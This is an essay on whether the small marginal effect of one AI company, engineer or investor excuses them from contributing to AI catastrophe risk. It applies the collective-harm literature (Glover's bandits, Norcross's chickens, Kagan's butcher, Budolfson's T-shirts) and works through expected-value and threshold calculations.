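# Whether a negligible marginal contribution excuses a single AI developer or researcher

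## The excuse and the cases it is meant to cover

Building an advanced AI system takes the work and money of many people. Researchers design the models, engineers write the code that trains them, companies organise the effort and sell the results, and investors pay for the computers. Many of these people think the work carries some risk of an AI catastrophe, an event caused by advanced AI that kills or permanently disempowers most of humanity. Most of them could also say, with some justification, that AI development would look much the same if they had stayed out.

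The no-difference excuse starts from that observation. It is the claim that a person does no wrong by contributing to a collective harm, because their own contribution changes the outcome negligibly or not at all. Philosophers have argued about it since at least 1975, mostly using examples such as pollution, voting and weapons research. In AI, the excuse has to cover contributors of very different sizes, where a contributor is any company, engineer or investor whose action adds to AI development.

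The excuse also tempts people at the edge of the field. *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (Matuschak, 2023) is a designer's working notes on whether to build systems around language models. He asked whether designing such systems, or even talking about them in public, would increase the risk enough to oblige him to stop. The word "enough" leaves room for the excuse because it implies that some increases in risk are too small to matter. He also saw that a strict answer would mean largely giving up his career.

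### The argument

Set out in steps, the excuse has a factual premise and a moral one.

1. My act makes no more than a negligible difference to the harm.
2. If an act makes no more than a negligible difference to a harm, that harm gives no serious moral reason against the act.

The harm is therefore not a serious moral reason against my act. If there is no other reason against it, such as a promise or law it would break, I do no wrong.

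Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, discusses a slightly stronger version, which says that if acting in a certain way will make no difference, there is no reason to act in that way. Her examples are a single driver's effect on the climate, a cup of fair-trade coffee and a vote in a national election. She calls the task of finding the mistake in this argument the Problem of Collective Harm, and she thinks that if no mistake can be found, morality will have no force in a wide range of cases where it should. Apart from accepting the conclusion, she sees two ways to respond. One is to reject the factual premise and argue that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. The other is to grant that premise, reject the moral one, and look for a reason that does not depend on the difference the act makes.

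The argument also works only if "negligible" means the same thing in both premises, and its meaning can easily shift. A contribution can be negligible relative to the total harm and still be very large in absolute terms. One five-hundred-thousandth of 800 million deaths is 1,600 deaths, which nobody would call negligible on their own. The moral premise is plausible only for effects that would be negligible on their own.

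### Glover's bandits

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, noticeably harming one person. A week later the bandits plan a second raid but have moral doubts, until one of them finds a way round them. They tie up the villagers and find a hundred beans in every bowl, and each bandit takes one bean from each bowl.

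The bandits have eaten all 10,000 beans, a hundred each, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Yet no bandit has taken more than one bean from any villager. Glover, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), writes that the pleasure of eating one bean "is below the discrimination threshold", meaning it is too small for a person to notice. If harms too small to notice count as zero, no bandit has done any harm.

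Glover thinks this is absurd. Under his principle of divisibility, if a hundred acts like mine together cause noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm rather than none. Each bandit in the second raid has therefore taken a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch, the same amount he took in the first raid.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes something similar in the release of AI models. Suppose that a company's chief executive would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, and applies this limit to one new model. The same limit would then seem to apply to the next model, and to every rival's models as well. After a few dozen releases, Häggström points out, humanity is more likely extinct than alive. (If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of survival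 falls below half at the thirty-fifth.)

The bandit example shows that small harms which certainly add up are not zero. If one bandit had stayed at home, the village would have kept a hundred more beans. An engineer cannot identify a similar share of the harm, because a catastrophe that kills everyone either happens or does not. Glover treats such all-or-nothing outcomes separately. His example is an election that a candidate loses with 999 votes against 1,000 and wins with 1,001. He holds that a vote which does not tip the result has no effect on who wins, so someone who cares only about outcomes needs some other reason to cast it. He even doubts that divisibility covers a lone person who runs a heater during a power shortage while everyone else saves electricity, since no noticeable harm ever builds up. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his general position as the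 view that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong, though acts that seem to make no difference often have further effects that do.

### Three grounds for calling the difference negligible

Glover sorts the excuse by the reason people give for it: the act makes little difference, one person changes nothing, or someone else will do it anyway. People in AI give the same reasons, and each is a separate factual claim.

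Suppose an engineer speeds up a piece of training code, and a dangerous model arrives an hour sooner than it would have. Her effect looks trivial beside the whole enterprise, but Glover warns that the size of a problem can mislead. Saving one person from starvation does not end world hunger, but it matters just as much as it would if no one else were hungry. The engineer therefore needs to know what difference that hour makes, and she cannot learn this by comparing her work with that of thousands of colleagues.

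Slack in the project may instead act as a buffer that absorbs the effect of small individual contributions. For example, if the training run is waiting for a shipment of chips, the time the engineer saves on the code won't make the run start any sooner. On this ground, the effect on the outcome is usually exactly zero.

The remaining ground is replacement, meaning that another person or company would make the contribution if this contributor did not. Glover's example is a scientist who takes a job in chemical-weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly according to Glover, that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover says the same argument would defend a hired killer or a supervisor of the gas chambers at Bergen-Belsen, since someone else can always be found to do the job. He thinks anyone who judges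 acts by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute, although most people stop taking it seriously after hearing these examples.

AI companies can reason in the same way about their rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that one of his concerns was that a company may hesitate to slow down because a competitor could carry on. Some companies' safety policies also let them consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released.

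Each ground depends on different evidence. How much an hour matters depends on how risk grows with AI progress, absorption depends on where the bottlenecks are, and replacement depends on who else is available and willing. An engineer with rare skills may have no replacement and still find that a buffer absorbs her work. A large company can't claim that its effect is tiny, but it may argue with some force that others would replace it.

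### Neighbouring defences

Some people who work at AI companies say that their work lowers the risk on balance, because they do safety research or make a careful company stronger against careless ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, weighed such considerations publicly when he explained why he was joining Anthropic. People who give this defence claim to make a difference for the better, so evidence that one person's work has little effect would count against it. They can consistently add that a replacement would have done the dangerous part of the job but not the protective part. Glover's scientist could offer a crude version of this defence if he took the weapons job and worked as slowly as he could without being dismissed. His defence would then rest on the harm he prevents, not on the excuse that he makes no difference.

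Whether an act is wrong is also a separate question from whether the agent is to blame for it. A junior engineer whose employer has misled her about the dangers may do something wrong and deserve little blame. Conversely, someone who did nothing wrong may still have to make amends. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz that Nefsky discusses, two friends go for a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. The friend at the car may owe the gardener an apology or a share of the cost, because the picnic was a joint project. Despite its name, the no-difference excuse is meant to show that the act is not wrong and so needs no pardon.

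### A 10% chance of 8 billion deaths

The excuse is easier to test with numbers, even invented ones. Stipulate, then, that AI development as a whole carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive, and that without it the chance of this catastrophe would be zero. The expected number of deaths is the number in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability:

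0.10 × 8 billion + 0.90 × 0 = 800 million.

The figure of 800 million deaths is an expected value, since either everyone dies or nobody dies from this cause. Häggström does the same kind of calculation for a single model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and gets 8,000 expected deaths, though he adds that decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small chances by very large losses. The stipulation leaves out future generations, which would make the total far larger. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, which a full judgement of any contributor would have to weigh.

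A 10% probability of AI catastrophe is close to what AI researchers themselves report. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts asked three versions of this question, and when it pooled them, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

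*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median had been 5% the year before, with a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that all three wordings produced medians of 5% or 10% in that earlier round, so the result does not depend on one wording. The newer answers date from December 2024, and only about one in ten invitees replied. The survey also probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less.

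The stipulated case is harsher than the survey question, however, because people can survive permanent disempowerment. Forecasts that count deaths tend to be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Its own panel of 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

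Some people inside the companies give higher estimates than the forecasting panels. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He was giving his own view, not the company's. So a 10% chance that everyone dies is high for the forecasting panels but ordinary among worried insiders. A reader who prefers a lower number can scale everything down in proportion.

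### Dividing the total

The average share is the total expected harm divided by the number of contributions. Suppose five AI companies have a total of 10,000 technical staff and $500 billion of investment. The three cases are one of the companies, one engineer on the technical staff, and one investor who supplied $1 million.

| Contributor | Part of the whole | Average share, in expected deaths | Change in the chance of catastrophe that would equal it |
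|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 of 5 | 160 million | 2 percentage points |
| Engineer | 1 of 10,000 | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Investor | $1 million of $500 billion | 1,600 | 1 in 5 million |

At a 3% chance of catastrophe the shares would be 48 million, 24,000 and 480.

These are three ways of dividing the same 800 million deaths, so adding them together would count each death more than once. If each company employs 2,000 of the technical staff, the shares of one company's staff add up to 160 million, the same deaths already assigned to the company. The investors' shares also add up to the same 800 million.

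An average share is only the result of a division. It does not say what would happen if the contributor stayed out. That is the marginal effect: the difference between what happens if one contributor acts and what happens if that contributor does not, with others' behaviour responding as it would. Replacement is already inside this comparison, since the world without this engineer is the world in which someone else may have her job. Nobody can know the marginal effect in advance, so a decision has to rest on the expected difference, which is the marginal effect averaged over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. When the only possibilities are 8 billion deaths or none, the formula is short:

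expected difference = (chance of catastrophe if the contributor acts − chance if the contributor does not) × 8 billion.

The last column of the table comes from solving this formula in reverse. For the company's expected difference to equal its average share, its departure would have to lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If its staff and customers moved to the other four companies and the chance fell only to 9.9%, the expected difference would be 8 million deaths, a twentieth of its average share. If the company had been the most careful of the five, its departure might raise the chance to 10.5%, so its presence would save 40 million lives in expectation. If its departure ended a race among the others, the expected difference could be well above 160 million deaths.

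Unlike average shares, which come from dividing the total, expected differences need not add up to it. Suppose that any one of the five companies would be enough, on its own, to produce the full 10% risk. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the harm, so removing one changes nothing. Each company could then truthfully say that its expected difference is zero, although closing all five would prevent 800 million expected deaths.

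## Why a tiny chance of a huge harm can equal an average share

Most contributors can say only that their own effect is very probably zero, which leaves a small chance of a large effect. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, think this small chance is enough to defeat the excuse. They deny that the contribution is negligible, arguing that even one that will almost certainly change nothing can have an expected effect as large as its average share of the harm. They developed this argument for a different case, buying meat from factory farms.

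### One chance in 10,000

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes an early version of this argument, which Peter Singer published in 1980. Singer grants that the poultry industry does not respond to each person who gives up chicken. But he argues that at some point the number of vegetarians must be large enough to close a factory farm or keep a new one from opening. Suppose that one new vegetarian in every 10,000 makes this happen and saves 100,000 birds. A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds has the same expected value as saving ten for certain, so a utilitarian should rank the two equally.

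Alastair Norcross gave the argument its best-known numbers in 2004. He imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that responds only when 10,000 of them stop, by breeding 250,000 fewer birds a year. He says that the 10,000 is a guess and that the true figure doesn't matter. For one more person who gives up chicken, the expected number of birds spared each year is

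1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25,

which is exactly what that person would have eaten. If the industry responded to every 1,000 people instead, the chance would be ten times as large and the number of birds a tenth as large, and the answer would still be 25.

The argument works only if the harm grows as the chance shrinks. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham adapt another of Norcross's stories, about a chocolate mousse whose special ingredient comes from torturing puppies. One restaurant kills a puppy for every 10 orders, and a more efficient one kills a puppy for every 100,000. A customer at the second restaurant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a single puppy's death, about the same as an average American driver's chance of killing someone in the next month. Aylsworth and Pham think that a duty to refuse this mousse would demand more caution than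 people normally expect of themselves. Even if they are right, Norcross's arithmetic is still correct, because the customer's expected difference equals her average share, though both are now only a hundred-thousandth of a puppy.

On Norcross's numbers, 9,999 out of 10,000 people who keep eating chicken do no harm by it, so why should they act on the expected harm? Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, admits that most acts with bad expected results turn out well, but takes it for granted that consequentialists condemn them anyway. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, gives some support for this with two examples. It is wrong to speed through a residential area because one is late for work, or to bounce a ball around the launch button of a nuclear missile for fun, even though both will probably end harmlessly.

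### The butcher's crates

In Kagan's example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, one new crate for every 25 sales. Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total sales. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, all 25 make a difference, because the butcher would not have ordered the crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy, he orders two crates and none of the 67 makes a difference. Even the 50th customer doesn't, because without her the next person in line would have been the 50th.

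So the customer's place in the queue is irrelevant, and her purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she knows nothing about the total, she has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so her expected effect is one chicken.

Kagan reaches this answer without dividing the harm among the contributors, a method he rejects. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Division credits each with five lives, but any one of them could have left to save someone else and the 25 would still have been saved. In the butcher's case, the expected effect equals the average share only because the customer doesn't know how many others will buy. If she learned that exactly 66 other people would buy that day, she would know that her purchase would make no difference, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists would then have no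 objection to it, other things equal.

### The general formula

A threshold is a total of contributions at which the harm jumps, and a pivotal contribution is one that takes the total across a threshold. Let K be the number of contributions that other people make. Suppose the harm rises by h₁ when the total reaches t₁, by h₂ when it reaches t₂, and so on. One more contribution takes the total from K to K + 1, so it is pivotal at threshold tⱼ only if the others stop exactly one short of it. Writing P for probability,

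expected difference = the sum over all thresholds j of hⱼ × P(K = tⱼ − 1).

The formula assumes that K is the same whether or not this person contributes. If someone else would step in for her, her absence raises K and the formula gives the wrong answer.

Suppose first that thresholds come at regular intervals, one for every T contributions, and that each adds the same harm h. The formula then reduces to h multiplied by the chance that K is one short of a multiple of T. If K is equally likely to be at any of the T positions between one threshold and the next, that chance is 1/T, so the expected difference is h/T. The average share is also h/T, since every T contributions bring one jump. (A few contributions may be left over after the last threshold, but they hardly affect the average when there are many thresholds.)

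This condition can hold even if the contributor knows roughly how many others there are. Suppose her uncertainty about that number, K, follows a bell curve whose standard deviation (the typical size of her error) is T/2, half the distance between thresholds. Her chance of being just below a threshold is then within 1.5% of 1/T, wherever the curve is centred. In Norcross's example, a typical error of 5,000 people would be enough.

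Aylsworth and Pham work through a similar case for a hamburger chain. A steer yields 570 pounds of beef, which makes 4,560 two-ounce burgers, or about 4,100 if a tenth goes to waste. The chain can only slaughter whole steers, so each burger has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of requiring another steer, however many customers the chain has. A man who eats one burger every Friday for thirty years eats 1,560 burgers, so on these numbers the chance that at least one of them requires another steer is roughly 30%. That is higher than Aylsworth and Pham suggest when they say he is "highly unlikely" ever to make a difference to a steer. His expected effect is 0.38 of a steer, which is also the amount he eats once waste is included.

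Thresholds need not be evenly spaced if there are enough of them and nobody knows where they are. Nye describes how the philosopher Avram Hiller applies this to greenhouse gases, which can contribute to many floods and storms. Any kilogram of gas is as likely as any other to cross a threshold, so Hiller assigns each emission a proportional share of the total expected harm. He assumes that the 1,840 tonnes an average American emits in a lifetime cause the loss of one human life. The expected harm of a 40-kilometre Sunday drive, which emits 14.1 kilograms, is then the loss of about 5.4 hours of someone's life.

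Getting the average share from a single threshold requires much more ignorance about what others will do. Suppose n people could contribute, and a harm H occurs if at least t of them do. For any one person, the number of others who contribute, K, can be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. If all n values are equally likely, the chance that K is t − 1, so that her contribution triggers the harm, is 1/n, whatever t is. Her expected difference is therefore H/n, which is the average share when all n contribute. But she must think it equally likely that none of the others will contribute, that half will, or that all will. People are rarely that ignorant, and Budolfson objects that Kagan uses 1/n in cases where people know much more.

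### Adding up the successive effects

Gibbard had already defended dividing by n in his 1971 dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Coordination*. In a passage that Budolfson quotes, he discusses "gas cheats", people who do not cooperate when the gas supply is under strain. He imagines adding them one at a time. The first has some effect, perhaps none, in a world with no other cheats, the second has some effect in a world with one, and so on up to the last. If H(k) is the harm that k contributions cause, then

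[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n − 1)] = H(n) − H(0).

Everything on the left cancels except the last total and the first. The successive effects therefore add up to the whole harm, and their average is the whole harm divided by n, wherever the thresholds are. If n contributions together do harm, at least one of the successive effects must be harmful. Nobody can consistently say that the total is terrible and that one more contribution would never matter, however many others there were.

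However, a contributor's own effect is only one of the n terms. If K others contribute, her effect is H(K + 1) − H(K), and the other terms describe situations she is not in. With the five AI companies that are each enough to produce the full risk, the first adds all the expected deaths and the next four add none. The average effect is a fifth of the total, but when all five are operating, each adds nothing to the risk the other four already produce.

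Her expected difference weights each term by the chance that she is in that position. It equals Gibbard's average if all n positions are equally likely, and otherwise it can be anything from the smallest term to the largest. Gibbard recommends the division when the gas system is likely to be under strain even if everyone cooperates. That condition matters because an extra cheat is then likely to do damage.

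The argument also works only if the number of people is finite. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden imagines infinitely many people who each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One more flip can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no individual flip makes a difference, even though together the flips can send everyone to hell.

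### Ninety-nine others who each toss a coin

The chance of being pivotal can be far from 1/n. In a small example, 100 people can each contribute to a harm, which occurs if enough of them do. One of them is deciding whether to contribute, and each of the other 99 independently contributes with probability one half. If all 100 contribute, her average share of the harm is 1/100.

Suppose it takes 51 acts to cause the harm. She is pivotal if exactly 50 of the others act. The chance of that is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 99, divided by the 2⁹⁹ equally likely combinations of choices the others could make:

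P(K = 50) = C(99, 50) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.08.

This chance is eight times 1/100. If the harm takes 80 acts, her act makes the difference only if exactly 79 others act. The same calculation puts the chance of that at about 7 in 10 billion, some 15 million times smaller than 1/100.

| Acts needed for the harm | Chance that she is pivotal | Chance of the harm if she acts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7 in 10 billion | almost 100% |
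| 51 | 8 in 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 7 in 10 billion | 9 in 10 billion |

When the harm takes 80 acts, her chance of being pivotal is tiny, but so is the chance that the harm happens. There is hardly any expected harm to divide, so this case does little to excuse her part in a serious danger. The excuse is much stronger when 21 acts are enough. About 50 people will act and the harm is practically certain, so the average share among those who act is about a fiftieth of it. Yet each of them has only 7 chances in 10 billion of being pivotal, because the others will almost certainly pass the threshold anyway.

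### The chance of deciding an election

Political scientists and philosophers have studied the same calculation for voting, where a candidate needs one more vote than the other. Their models' results vary greatly with what the voter knows. Suppose there are a million other voters, and each independently supports the first candidate with probability exactly 50%. The chance of a tie, which makes one more vote decisive, is about 8 in 10,000, or 800 times one in a million. If the probability is 50.5% instead, the chance falls below one in a trillion trillion. Budolfson cites a model of this kind by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, in which a vote in a large electorate has almost no chance of being decisive if the voter reliably knows that one candidate has even a modest lead.

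Real voters don't know the probability to the nearest half a per cent. If a voter thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, her chance of deciding the election is about 10 in a million. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, her chance is almost exactly one in a million, because every possible number of votes for the first candidate is equally likely. If she is sure that it lies between 52% and 58%, her chance is close to zero again. Her chance depends mostly on whether she considers a tie realistic, and then on how wide her range is.

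Derek Parfit used the chance of a decisive vote to argue in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that voting can be worth the trouble. Nye updates his calculation with an average chance of 1 in 60 million of deciding a US presidential election, and a population of 326 million citizens. He imagines a candidate called Kang who will enslave and torture every citizen if he wins, and who has rigged the voting booths to pay $50 to anyone who votes for him. If h is the harm to one citizen, the expected harm of a vote for Kang is

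1/60 million × 326 million × h ≈ 5.4h.

Taking the $50 is therefore more than five times as bad, in expectation, as doing to one person what Kang would do to everybody. The result exceeds an equal division among all citizens, which would be h each. (Fewer people vote than are citizens, so the gap is smaller if one divides by the number of voters.)

The chance of casting the deciding vote varies widely between states. For a voter in Wyoming, where the result is rarely in doubt, Nye uses a chance of 1 in 30 billion, which is 500 times smaller than the average and about 90 times smaller than 1 in 326 million. He then considers a candidate whose climate policy would save 326 million lives. This figure is generous because it assumes the policy would eliminate every citizen's lifetime emissions, although it would reach net zero only in 2050. A vote for this candidate in Wyoming would save 0.0109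 lives in expectation, or about 317 days of one person's life. If the policy cut emissions by only 1%, the vote would still save about three days.

An expected difference can be much smaller than an average share and still be too large to ignore. Hedden argues that if a chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the pleasure 100 people would get from eating one chicken each, then buying a chicken is wrong even if it raises expected production by only about a hundredth of a bird. To defeat the excuse, a consequentialist only has to show that the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, not that the marginal and average effects are equal.

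Hedden notes that the expected benefit falls further once voters allow for the possibility that they have picked the wrong candidate. If a mistaken vote would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, someone who is 75% sure of her choice should halve the figure, and someone who is 50% sure has no reason of this kind to vote.

Hedden thinks voters are unusually well informed, because they can use polls and a published voting rule to estimate how far they are from the threshold. He argues that a shopper has no idea how many chickens other people will buy or how many purchases it takes to change production, so her expected effect stays close to the average. Norcross reports in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* that recent critics of the appeal to expected utility mostly argue that the causal mechanisms are more complex than its defenders suppose. Budolfson, one of these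 critics, thinks meat buyers are much more like voters in a lopsided race.

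## When contributors know they are far from a threshold

Budolfson makes his case with an imaginary shirt maker, Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, far more than he is likely to need, and sells the leftovers cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. The purchase that takes sales from 18,000 to 18,001 would therefore cross a threshold and cause 5,000 extra shirts to be printed.

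Budolfson says that for a customer who knows how Richard runs his business, the expected effect of buying a shirt is essentially zero. Someone who reasoned about these shirts as Singer, Norcross and Kagan reason about chickens might instead give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be made, which is an expected effect of one shirt.

He doesn't calculate a figure, but the pivotality formula gives one if we stipulate what the customer believes. Suppose her uncertainty about the number of other buyers, K, follows a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall in the usual range. She makes a difference only if exactly 18,000 other people buy, which is six standard deviations above the centre:

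5,000 × P(K = 18,000) ≈ 5,000 × 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Her expected effect is about 6 in 100 million of a shirt.

### Where the 1-in-n reasoning goes wrong

Budolfson reads his opponents' argument in two ways. On one reading, if you know that n people acting together would have some effect E, but you don't know how many of them will act, then your own expected effect is E/n. He calls this argument invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. For example, Richard's customer doesn't know how many shirts he will sell this month, but she knows that the number will almost certainly be far from 18,000.

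A more charitable reading adds the premise that you have no other evidence about what your act will do. The conclusion is then much more plausible, since a person who knows only the average effect has no better estimate to use. Budolfson calls this version unsound, because the added premise is generally false. People can find out how elections and supply chains work, and from that they can often learn something about how far they are from a threshold.

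Neither diagnosis conflicts with the pivotality formula. Budolfson disputes the probability people put into it, because he thinks the true probability is far smaller than 1/n in most large markets.

### A small buffer can be enough

Budolfson's evidence is the slack he finds at every stage between the shopper and the farm. When meat passes its date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf, the seller can send it to a dog-food plant, much as Richard sells his leftovers to the neighbour. Budolfson admits that these buffers are smaller than Richard's, but he thinks their size matters less than how sure we can be that some slack will be there.

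The T-shirt numbers show why. Keep the distance between normal sales and the threshold at 3,000 shirts, and change only how well the customer can predict sales:

| Standard deviation of her estimate | Expected effect of one purchase |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00000006 of a shirt |
| 1,000 | 0.02 of a shirt |
| 1,500 | 0.18 of a shirt |
| 3,000 | 0.40 of a shirt |

A buffer of 3,000 shirts does little to reduce a customer's expected effect if her typical error is also 3,000. If her typical error were 50, a buffer of only 300 would reduce her expected effect much more, to about six ten-millionths of a shirt.

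Budolfson also argues that farmers respond weakly to the signals that do reach them. American ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and accept whatever price they get. Those who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise the maximum their permits allow. He thinks herds would hardly change even if one purchase somehow moved the price of cattle by a cent.

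He makes the same point about electricity. When one person switches off the lights, the change is lost to rounding when the power company adds up its meter readings. This example is less convincing, since generators have to supply the energy a lamp uses whether or not any meter is precise enough to register it.

Budolfson himself points out an ugly consequence of the view that buffers excuse the buyer. In a society of utilitarians, factory farmers could deliberately raise and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase had any effect. They would then have made it acceptable to buy their products by inflicting more suffering. Budolfson takes this to show that the philosophical problem would remain even if he were wrong about how real markets work.

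### When the buffer absorbs a whole group

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that buffers create the conflict that is supposed to worry consequentialists. A moral theory is in trouble if people can all follow it correctly and still bring about a result that is bad by its own standard. But if everyone else is determined to cause a harm and my refusal would achieve nothing, then a theory that excuses me is not mistaken, and the fault lies with the others.

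Chappell therefore compares how many people would have to change their behaviour to use up the buffer with how many would change it if morality required them to. If too few are willing, they can't prevent the harm even together, so the group has no better reason to abstain than each member has. If enough are willing, he argues, no member has grounds for being so confident that the buffer will hold.

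Richard's shop is a case of too few willing people, perhaps more clearly than Budolfson intended. Taken literally, Richard's rule is to print 20,000 shirts even after a month in which he sells none, so all 15,000 of his usual customers could stay away for a month without reducing the next print run. The example shows that a threshold does not guarantee a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it, but it is not a case of individually harmless purchases that together cause harm.

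Suppose that Richard has exactly 15,000 customers and would print 5,000 fewer shirts if sales fell below 10,000. If only 1,000 customers are willing to stop buying on moral grounds, their boycott changes nothing, but if 8,000 are willing, they can prevent 5,000 shirts by stopping together. Suppose that one of the 8,000 thinks any number of the other 7,999, from none to all, is equally likely to stop. She then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being the person who brings sales below 10,000, so her expected effect is 5,000/8,000, or 0.625 of a shirt, which is also an equal share of what the 8,000 could achieve.

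But suppose she knows that the other 7,999 will go on buying. Her own purchase then has no effect. If all 8,000 are consequentialists who are equally sure of one another, each acts correctly by the theory, but together they cause 5,000 shirts to be made that they could have prevented. Chappell's reply works against buffers only if people are seldom this certain about what others will do. For an AI engineer, the relevant group is everyone who would leave the field if they came to think they should, and she may have very little idea how large it is.

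### A 5% doubt about the buffer

The figure of 6 in 100 million depends on the customer being certain of the rest of the story. She has to be sure that Richard will stick to his rule, that his sales records are accurate, and that the bell curve is right even six standard deviations from its centre. Suppose instead that she is 95% confident in the buffer and gives 5% to the possibility that there is none, in which case each purchase has an expected effect of one shirt. Her overall expected effect is

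0.95 × 0.00000006 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05 of a shirt.

The 5% doubt about the buffer raises the answer to about 5% of the average share, more than 800,000 times its earlier value. Almost all of the new answer comes from the possibility that she is wrong about the buffer.

With the stipulated 10% chance of 8 billion deaths, the engineer's average share was 80,000 expected deaths and the investor's was 1,600. If each puts the chance that there is no buffer at 5%, these figures fall to 4,000 and 80. The engineer would need to put that chance below 1 in 80,000 to bring her figure below one expected death. The calculation sets the expected difference without a buffer equal to the average share, so it leaves out replacement.

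Even a long record may justify less confidence than it seems to. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) discusses an imaginary sandwich chain that the philosopher Andrew Chignell invented to support Budolfson's side. Monthly demand has stayed between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches for ten years, and the chain orders a million chickens a month as long as demand stays in that range. Below it, the chain orders 5,000 fewer chickens for every 100,000 fewer sandwiches.

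Isaacs and colleagues calculate that a customer who buys 20 sandwiches, which use one chicken, still adds more than 0.08 of a chicken to expected production. If the harm to a chicken is more than 12 times the benefit of eating the sandwiches, a consequentialist should still object. They say the customer would need to be more than 99% confident that demand will stay between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens' worth of sandwiches to bring the effect below a thousandth of a chicken. They concede that a hundred-year record could make Chignell's example stronger.

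### What shoppers can learn from waste

Ordinary shoppers have much less information than Richard's customer. In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018) agree with Budolfson that the expected effect depends on how the economy works, and they accept that supply chains contain buffers. But they deny that knowing this gives a shopper any idea how far she is from a threshold.

Some slack works like an egg warehouse that the producer refills only when it is nearly empty. Shoppers have to buy a warehouse full of eggs before the next order goes out, so the warehouse is a large threshold, and if a shopper doesn't know how full it is, their purchase could fall anywhere between two refills. Other slack is a steady loss, such as the chickens a firm throws away because tracking them would cost more than they are worth. The firm loses the same number whether people buy more or less,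 so this waste doesn't absorb changes in demand.

Isaacs and colleagues illustrate steady waste with two imaginary shops. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, and ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand. ProdigalCo throws away far more meat, but its orders rise and fall with its sales just as Frugalmart's do, so one more purchase has the same expected effect at either shop.

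Richard's shop differs from both because his print run doesn't follow his ordinary sales. Budolfson also stipulates that the paper shirts fall apart after a month, so Richard never carries stock over. McMullen and Halteman argue that in real shops, an unsold chicken stays in the inventory and may affect the next order or the one after that. A purchase that misses today's threshold can therefore bring a later threshold closer, while a vote has no further effect once the election is over.

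One reply to the point about ranchers is that, across the whole industry, some farmers do respond to a small fall in price. Most absorb it and carry on, but those already close to leaving may sell their land or switch to another kind of farming. In the chicken industry, many growers carry heavy debts and work on short contracts, so a fall in demand can leave one of them waiting longer for the next delivery of birds.

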